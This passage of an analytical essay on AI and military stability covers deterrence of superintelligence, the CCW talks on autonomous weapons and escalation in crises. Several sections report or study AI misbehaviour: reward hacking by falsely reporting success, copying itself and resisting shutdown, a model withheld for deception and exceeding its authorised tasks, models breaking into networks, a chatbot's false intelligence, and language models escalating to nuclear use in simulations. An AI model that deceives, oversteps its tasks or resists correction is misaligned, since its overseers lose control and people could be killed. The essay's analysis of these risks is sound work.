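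*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that counting chips and data centres is a poor way to judge a rival's progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much of its performance to better algorithms. A state might overlook an advance like that until it was too late. It might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance. Spying to find out could make matters worse, because the same spies could steal the technology.

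Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. The power-grid example is weak support for their argument, because an attacker knows when it is attacking a grid, while an AI company could drift into fully automated research without ever deciding to cross a line.

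#### Carrying out the threat

Sabotage might also fail. Countries can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere, and a government could try to hide its project or spread it across many sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that the threat of sabotage may not be believable. America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. Its leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

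A rival might not want to attack at all. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, suggests in his chapter of the Kreps collection that China could let the United States lead, then steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them. In that case, sabotage would damage the research China hoped to exploit.

Even a believable threat may not deter a country from trying. Mueller and two RAND colleagues observe in a critique that it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because it would push the country towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the country protected its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race,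 but it gives up much of the claim that deterrence would stop one.

Other researchers at RAND prefer making AI projects harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for a more resilient AI industry, so that an attack would achieve less and the United States could keep developing the technology. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only if the projects remain vulnerable. If a government protects its data centres for defensive reasons, a rival may think it is preparing to race without interference.

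### Why racing for dominance could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of a race to superintelligence believe about it. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that, if these assumptions are true, the race is too dangerous to be worth entering.

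If superintelligence would leave China defenceless, for example, China has a strong reason to attack an American project before it is finished. It might use cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike and hope to contain the war. The paper considers three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

- China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race against.
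- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the number of people and the amount of electricity it would need.
- China might think it could win the race itself, but only if the race was so close that neither side had time for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem, because preventing China from stealing the technology and erasing the American lead would make an attack more tempting. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict. The results of war games depend heavily on the rules and players, so this one shows only that the scenario is plausible, not that it is likely.

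A country that escaped attack would still have to control the AI system it had built. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be an equally serious threat to its owner if the owner lost control of it. The rapid leap that Katzke and Futerman consider necessary for a decisive advantage would also leave little time to develop and test methods of control. If the country did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy that an American project was supposed to defend.

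On these assumptions, each side would rather stop than race, provided it trusted the other to stop too. Critics reject different parts of the argument:

- *Decisive advantage.* Fearon denies that AI is likely to overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is right, there is much less reason for preventive war, but also much less reason to race for dominance.
- *A sudden leap.* Wildeford and Delaney think progress may stay gradual enough for rivals to keep up.
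- *Well-informed governments.* Rendall and colleagues suspect that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

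Someone who denies that AI will give a decisive advantage cannot use that advantage to justify the race. But the two governments may disagree about this. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though they see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. A government convinced that AI will be decisive could race against one that is not, and it might not face a preventive attack until the other side changed its mind. It would still risk losing control of its AI.

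The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* also applies only to countries racing for dominance. The paper acknowledges that when it was published, most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead over China. A country can seek better drones, faster planning or a stronger economy without expecting to disarm anyone, and the paper gives no reason to stop that kind of competition.

### A threshold that protects second strike

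These arguments suggest that no state should build or deploy an AI system that puts a rival's second strike at risk. This threshold is narrower than a limit on AI as a whole and would allow ordinary military leads. A state could use AI to defend a border or plan supplies, even if this made it much stronger, as long as its nuclear rivals could still retaliate.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which explores how devices built into AI chips might support agreements, similarly proposes that states guarantee their AI development would not undermine others' nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power shifted. This principle has a precedent in a 1990 declaration by the United States and the Soviet Union that they wanted to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and give priority to weapons that could survive one.

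The threshold is harder to apply to systems built for defense. Suppose a country wants to protect its ports and undersea cables from sabotage. It uses an AI model to identify suspicious vessels from seabed microphones, underwater drones and satellite images. The system works well, so the navy extends it farther out to sea, where it eventually begins to detect a rival's missile submarines.

A rival has to plan for what the navy's system can do, so the navy's intentions cannot settle whether it has crossed the threshold. A network that can track submarines only in coastal waters poses little danger to a rival with many submarines on the open ocean. The danger is much greater if the network can track all of them continuously and pass their positions to weapons in time for an attack. Upgrading the first network to the second might require only more sensors and a software update, with no obvious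 change in the AI model.

The threat also depends on the rival's nuclear forces. A country with submarines, mobile launchers and bombers could still retaliate by other means if its submarines became vulnerable. A country that relies on a single submarine at sea might lose its deterrent if that submarine could be reliably tracked. The same tracking network could therefore be acceptable to one nuclear power and intolerable to another. It could also become a threat when combined with missile defences that had seemed harmless when they were built.

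A workable rule would have to limit where the network operates and whether it can direct weapons, since neither the model's intelligence nor its stated purpose is a good guide to the threat it poses. The navy could keep watching its cables without monitoring the rival's patrol areas. But it would have trouble proving this, because revealing how well the sensors work would help saboteurs avoid them. The rival could use decoys or move its submarines, which might restore its deterrent without any agreement. It could also put its missiles on higher alert, in which case the network would have made nuclear war more likely.

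## Human control as the limit

A rule that keeps a navy's sensors out of a rival's patrol areas limits what the sensors may do, however advanced their software is. Many governments and campaigners want to limit weapons in general the same way. Their proposals would let AI become as capable as engineers can make it but reserve certain decisions for people, above all the decision to kill. A practical attraction is that nobody would have to measure a system's intelligence or agree on how much is too much.

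"Human control" can mean two things. People can control each use of force by deciding whom or what a weapon attacks. They can also control the AI system itself, meaning that it does what its operators intend and they can correct it or switch it off. A military can have either without the other. The automatic gun on a warship picks its own targets, but the crew knows how it behaves and can turn it off. An officer may approve every air strike and still have little control over the model that proposes the strikes, if the model leaves out evidence the officer needs.

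### What the rules require

The American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt.

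How much human control this limit requires depends almost entirely on the meaning of "appropriate". In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States told other governments that some functions suit a computer better than a person, and that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. On that view, a commander might exercise enough judgement by choosing a single target, or by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that finds its own targets.

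The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. In September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report on what an agreement might contain. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without a human operator intervening.

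The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the words "capable of" shortly before the group adopted the report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the definition does not depend on a system's purpose or main function, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on these. So a drone that can choose and attack targets by itself counts as an autonomous weapon even if its makers meant a pilot to fly it.

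This makes the definition very broad. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari considers a network in which any sensor can pass data to any weapon. Read literally, the definition might cover a sensor or a data-analysis program simply because it could help pick a target. Governments might then have to give it the legal review they give to weapons, and Sari doubts they intended this.

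The experts agreed less on what control requires. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that an earlier draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The final report still requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the laws of war, but Türkiye and Russia accepted this requirement on the understanding that it would change little. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. A week later, Russia said that states should choose the forms of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

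Russia, the United States and others also got parts of the text cut, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version omits references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still thought the report was a sufficient basis for negotiating one.

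### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, includes states that were merely open to the idea. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough.

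Magnus Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the majority conceded during the last night. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

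The experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that supporters should pursue one elsewhere. They could probably agree on stricter wording without Russia and the United States, but the treaty would not bind two of the countries whose weapons worry them most.

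### Four hard cases

Agreeing that people should control the use of force is easier than deciding what counts as control when a weapon has to act quickly, out of contact with its operators, or against many targets at once.

#### A missile seconds from impact

A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second might appear over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometres away, leaving the crew less than a minute and a half to respond. A missile three times as fast would leave them less than half a minute, and several might arrive together. The American paper of 2018 cites the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot systems as defences that can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. If a person had to approve each shot, the delay could result in the loss of the ship.

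Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single standard of control for every weapon may be too rigid, and that milder control may be enough for some defensive systems. On a ship, for example, the captain can decide when to switch a gun to automatic and which part of the sky it covers, and can switch it off. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook considers "meaningful human control", the phrase most campaigners use, useless without further refinement, and proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. A ship's gun does well by that test because it works for short periods, close to the ship, and against objects that few other things resemble.

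Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in den Bosch asked states during consultations in 2025 whether people could exercise control before a system selects its target. Anyone who accepts the ship's gun has to answer yes, and human control then no longer means, for any weapon, that a person approves every target. The dispute is then about how long a weapon may operate alone, over how large an area and against what.

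#### A drone that loses its link

If the enemy jams the radio link to a drone sent to attack a tank, the drone could fly home, continue towards the tank, or look for another target. The original 2012 version of the American directive addressed this situation for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. An uncrewed vehicle carrying such a weapon was not to choose new targets if it lost contact.

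It seems acceptable for the drone to continue towards the tank because a person chose the target, but that choice becomes less reliable with every minute. The crew may have surrendered since, or an ambulance may have stopped beside the tank, and the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A time limit would help, allowing the drone to continue for 30 seconds, for example, but not for 20 minutes.

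An enemy with a good jammer can easily defeat a drone that always turns back, and jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine. Armies therefore have a strong reason to let drones finish an attack alone. But a drone that can recognise a tank it has lost sight of can probably recognise a different tank. On the chair's reading, that ability makes it an autonomous weapon, even if its operators never let it choose a target.

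#### A swarm with one approval

A commander might approve a single attack by 50 drones on a column of armoured vehicles and let the drones divide the vehicles among themselves. In den Bosch told delegates that a "specific group of targets" means one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they give only a category, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. An order to destroy that column therefore differs from an order to destroy any armoured vehicle in the district.

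The distinction is sensible, but it may not hold once the attack on the column begins. After the first vehicles explode, the others will scatter, perhaps into a village. A drone then has to determine whether a truck behind a barn belonged to the formation, and the commander made no judgement about that truck. The American wording does not settle how many separate explosions one approval can cover. A stricter rule could require the drones to stop when the targets leave the area the commander looked at, but an enemy who knew of the rule would scatter even faster.

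#### An officer with hundreds of targets

An officer who reviews 300 AI-proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, the officer has to find three bad ones among 297 good ones, often with only the information the software provides. After a long run of correct proposals, people tend to trust the next one. This workload is realistic given the pace of the American strikes on Iran, although more than one officer presumably shared the work there.

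This officer satisfies the simplest version of human control, because a person approves every attack. Article 36 (2016), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, lists more demanding conditions, including predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time for judgement and intervention, and accountability. The officer might not meet most of these conditions, while the captain who switched on the ship's gun might meet them.

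A targeting program of this kind could also fall outside the UN definition, since a human operator intervenes before anyone dies. Counting approvals is therefore a poor test of control. A better test would be how often officers reject a proposal, and whether they have the time and independent evidence to do so.

### The case for a ban and the case against

The moral argument for a ban is that a decision to kill requires a kind of judgement that machines lack. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, calls this "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. A soldier may see that a man with a rifle is a frightened farmer, though no list of features would have identified him as one. Many supporters of a ban would still object if a machine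 made no mistakes, because they think it degrading for software to sort people into those who live and those who die.

The legal argument begins with the duties that the laws of war place on states and individuals. If nobody specifically decided on an attack, there may be nobody clearly responsible for it. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* identifies the critical step beyond today's drones as the ability to select targets that were unknown when the weapon was deployed. A commander deploying such a weapon cannot judge whether it is lawful to attack someone nobody yet knows about, only how the weapon is likely to behave.

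The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without risking attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. The restriction to military objects would exclude targets whose use can change, such as a bus that carries troops in the morning and may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The experts' report contains neither the prohibition nor the restriction.

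Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College made the opposing case in 2024. They argued that machines may make fewer mistakes than people and that moral objections have rarely stopped a weapon.

People make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, under great stress, reported that it was descending towards them. A machine does not panic or want revenge. If machines made fewer mistakes than people, more innocent people would die under a ban, and an appeal to dignity would be little comfort to their families.

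Supporters of a ban can answer that nobody has shown this for the situations that worry them. A system that performs well against missiles at sea may do badly in a town, where the enemy wears civilian clothes and tries to fool it. Its errors may also be linked in a way that a tired soldier's misjudgment of one house is not, since a fault in shared software could make a thousand drones misjudge every house of the same type on the same day.

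A lower error rate may not reduce the total harm. If people got 4% of strikes wrong and a machine got 2% wrong, the machine would cut the number of wrongful attacks over 1,000 strikes from 40 to 20. But if cheap autonomous weapons led a commander to order 3,000 strikes, the number would rise to 60. Defenders of the technology can fairly reply that this is an argument against ordering so many strikes, whether people or machines carry them out.

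Sceptics of a ban have considerable support from history. A Church council condemned the crossbow in 1139, but European armies kept using it for centuries. Campaigners can point to a 1995 CCW protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had adopted them widely, and to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which most countries joined. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five European neighbours of Russia announced that they were leaving it.

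These cases resemble that of very large bombs, which governments gave up when they had better uses for the effort. Blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not. Autonomous drones offer a great deal, particularly against an enemy with good jammers, so moral objections alone, whether or not they are right, are unlikely to persuade governments to give them up.

The ICRC's narrower proposal is the strongest in this debate. It would allow missile defences and anti-tank weapons, where the claim that machines err less is most plausible, but prohibit autonomous attacks on people, where a machine has to recognise surrender, injury and intention. The proposal would still be demanding for armies that use drones to hunt infantry.

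### Control over the AI system itself

All of this assumes that the machine works roughly as its operators expect. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it.

Developers train a large language model partly by rewarding good results, and it can learn to earn the reward in ways they did not intend, such as reporting success on a task it has not finished. Usually they notice and change the training. They would lose control if they failed to notice until the damage was irreversible, or if the system could prevent correction, perhaps by copying itself to computers they could not reach. Even without hating anyone, a capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal might resist being switched off, because a shutdown would stop it from finishing almost any task.

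OpenAI faced a milder version of the problem in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

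OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and withheld the model, which is how such tests should work, so this was not a loss of control. But the case shows that a leading company can train a frontier model at great expense and discover only afterwards that it is less trustworthy than intended. It is also unclear how much deception the tests missed, since a model that deceives well is harder to catch.

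Both of the reported faults would be serious in military work. The officer with 300 targets relies on the software's account of the evidence and never sees the buildings. If a model overstates its confidence or leaves out a sign that a building is a school, the officer's approval is no protection. A model that exceeds its task could do harm without any weapon. An agent ordered to map an enemy's network might break into it, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks, and the enemy could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack.

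Keeping such models out of autonomous weapons would remove only part of this danger. Anthropic has refused to license its present models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, yet American forces used Claude to assess intelligence and plan strikes against Iran, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In such work, the model's honesty matters more than whether it can fire a weapon. A sensible minimum would be to give officers evidence that does not pass through the model, and to give the model access only to the systems it needs. Armed forces would also have to repeat the tests whenever a company updates the model, because the new version may not behave as well as the old one.

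The UN text deals with this badly. In September the experts cut the requirements of predictability and reliability, among other wording, which the ICRC considered essential to meaningful human control. According to in den Bosch, the final report still requires that people can understand how a weapon's use and expected effects vary with the circumstances. That may be possible for a ship's gun, but nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model gives one answer and not another.

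### A limit that software can remove

The main weakness of human control as a stopping point is that it lets the underlying capability keep growing. An army can improve its drones' cameras, navigation and target recognition every year while a pilot approves each attack. Eventually the drones can do everything except give the final approval. The pilot's consent is then one step in a computer program, and a short software update may be enough to remove it.

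The UN definition partly addresses this. Because it covers what a system can do, an army could not exempt a drone by leaving its autonomous mode switched off. But the report requires control over such weapons and does not ban them, and it no longer refers to their design and development. A government could therefore build 100,000 drones that can hunt by themselves, promise to keep a pilot in charge of each, and break the promise during a war.

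The Tsar Bomba was also held below its full power, but each full-yield version would have meant building another huge bomb, with uranium in place of the lead. An army could remove human control from its whole fleet of drones overnight with a software update, and it would be most tempted to do so when it was losing and the enemy had jammed its pilots' radios.

Designers could make the change harder by leaving out the computer a drone needs to find targets alone, or by building the weapon so that it cannot fire without a coded signal from a person. Either step would turn a promise about how the weapon will be used into a limit on what it can do. It would also make the drone useless whenever its link failed, which is when armies most want autonomy.

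## Speed and escalation in a crisis

An army can keep a person in charge of every weapon and still end up in a war nobody wanted. In a crisis, governments act on warnings and on guesses about each other's plans, and they often avoid disaster by taking time to check. AI can shorten that time or make a false warning harder to recognise, even when every system works as its designers intended.

### Why a crisis becomes harder to stop

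President Kennedy and his advisers recorded 43 hours of meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study of language models in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that the group considered many of its most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. Leaders under stress tend to fix on the first ideas they hear and need time to see what is wrong with them.

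A government that detects incoming missiles has traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify the attack and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers, which predicts that hypersonic glide weapons will cut this to less than ten. AI-enabled guidance helps these weapons steer around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later, even though they are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. The shorter window matters most to a country that plans to launch its own missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them, and much less to one whose forces could survive the attack and retaliate.

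Opposing systems could also react to each other. Suppose two countries use software that recommends a higher alert whenever the other side's forces become more active. One country holds an exercise, and the other's software recommends dispersing its mobile missile launchers. The first country's software then classifies the dispersal as preparation for an attack. Each recommendation is reasonable given the available data. Five such steps take 50 minutes if officials approve each one in ten minutes, but 30 hours if each approval takes six hours, which gives officials more time to telephone the other capital.

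Nobody can easily test for this in advance, because no country will show a rival how its military AI works. According to AI Frontiers, opposing systems are likely to meet for the first time in a real confrontation. Leaders who believe that AI rewards whoever strikes first will also find it harder to wait. European leaders made a similar mistake before 1914, when they thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, a belief that trench warfare disproved.

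False alarms are hard to deal with because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, the probability that an alarm is real is:

(0.0001 × 0.999) / (0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

About ten in eleven alarms would be false, so officers would be right to doubt each one. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 100, and the same calculation would give a 91% chance that an alarm is real. A false report that frightens a government therefore makes its next false alarm more convincing, even though the sensors have not improved. AI also makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce. According to AI Frontiers, deepfakes and automated disinformation have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

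Leaders might also defer to a machine's advice without knowing it. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would follow an AI against their own judgement on a nuclear launch, and this is probably right about a chatbot that openly advises a president. But leaders rarely see raw evidence. A claim may pass through several people before it reaches them, and they may not know that a model produced it. Something similar happened at a lower level in the spring of 2026.

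### The false report about a Chinese ship

A false report nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship after an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, which summarises Lillis and Cohen's investigation. The familiar format apparently made the report look like ordinary intelligence work.

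Two of CNN's four unnamed sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the mistake and halted the operation.

Accounts differ on who found it. Schuler credits unnamed officials, as does *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026). The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report. In the other two accounts, the analyst created the report, so the newspaper may have garbled CNN's story. No account credits an automatic safeguard.

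CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". A Pentagon official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations.

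One of the unnamed sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. Boarding a Chinese ship on false evidence would have been a serious provocation, but China could have responded by protesting or by seizing an American ship. None of these accounts describes either government as considering nuclear weapons. There is fairly good evidence that a chatbot's error set military forces in motion, though it rests on one news organisation's anonymous sources, and any estimate of how close the two countries came to war is a guess.

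The military could have followed the ship while somebody checked the report, since a cargo ship covers perhaps 30 kilometres an hour. Instead, the decisive check came after aircraft had taken off. CNN's sources said that different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for checking the tools' output. If the military had required analysts to attach the original intelligence and mark which conclusions came from a model, a reader might have caught the error sooner.

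Checking also requires people who know how to do it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the early work on Project Maven, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But he also says that targeting declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Military Times reported that inquiries into the strike on the school in Minab came to focus on whether anyone had verified the target.

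### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne tested what language models do when they play the leaders themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. In each game, the two players led fictional countries loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and nearly 2,000 nuclear warheads, while the other had a larger army and about 350 warheads.

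On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose both a public signal and a private action. The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

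At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In 76% of games, the crisis escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike, which could destroy the other country. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices.

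Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne counted an observable response. The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Their signals were also a poor guide to their actions once the stakes rose. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had signaled.

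GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Its opponents did not always anticipate this change. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

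Earlier experiments had produced similar results. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

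#### What the results mean outside the game

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation by giving territory to the more aggressive side. They counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a country that struck alone could win. A real attacker would have to expect retaliation from surviving submarines. The prompts may also have encouraged risk-taking. They described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

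Payne replies that the models behaved very differently when given the same country profiles, so the historical framing cannot have determined the results. This explains the differences between models well, but it explains the high overall level of nuclear use less well, since all the models played under rules that favoured it. The study also had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

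A game is also very different from a nuclear command system. Payne acknowledges that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers cites an American defence law for 2025 that calls for keeping a person involved in such decisions, and a 2024 agreement between President Biden and President Xi that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It also cites an analysis of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Nuclear forces mostly aim at large targets chosen in advance, so they have less use for the rapid targeting that makes AI attractive in conventional war.

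These are strong reasons to doubt that a model will soon control a launch, but governments could change their minds. Payne mentions an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggests that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A government that thought its rivals doubted its threats would have a reason to automate them.

The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a real nuclear war. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is more useful because it shows that a model can seem cautious in one situation and become aggressive in another. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so time pressure alone may not have caused the change. Even so, armed forces should not assume that a model which gives cautious advice in an unhurried test will do the same in a crisis. The differences between the models also suggest that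 a government's choice of supplier could affect the advice it gets. Both findings matter even if a model only drafts options for a general, which is much closer to how armed forces already use AI.

### A threshold measured in minutes

The danger of haste suggests a limit based on time: no government should deploy a system that leaves leaders too little time to check a warning before a decision that could start or widen a war. The limit has to cover the leaders of rival countries too, because a missile that is harder to detect reduces warning time only for the country it threatens.

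Suppose a government has 20 minutes between a missile warning and its last chance to launch its own missiles. The durations below are invented, but a careful government would want to take each step.

| Step | Minutes needed | Finished at minute |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officers check that the satellite and its software are working | 2 | 2 |
| A separate crew looks for the missiles with radar | 6 | 8 |
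| Officers reach the leader and explain the evidence | 3 | 11 |
| The leader questions them and calls the rival government | 5 | 16 |
| The leader's order reaches the forces | 2 | 18 |

The government needs 18 minutes and has 20. Its rival then deploys glide weapons that cut the available time to eight minutes. The radar crew now finishes just as time runs out, before anyone has explained the evidence to the leader. The government is 10 minutes short, so the new weapons cross the threshold by a wide margin.

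AI could also help. If software combined the satellite and radar data and completed the first two steps in three minutes, the whole process would take 13 minutes. The leader would then have seven minutes for more questions in an attack with the older missiles, as long as the military did not use the time saved to demand a faster answer. Against the glide weapons, the government would still be five minutes short. A second check is only useful if it can contradict the first, so software that both raised the alarm and confirmed it would be a poor substitute for the radar crew.

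The two spare minutes might not be enough either. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. They fired at two friendly jets within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A legal officer noticed that the supposed missile carried a friendly marking, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports from the Navy's investigation. These accounts do not attribute the mistake to AI, but they show how slowly people can react even after learning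 that something is wrong. A five-minute delay would put the government in the example three minutes past its deadline.

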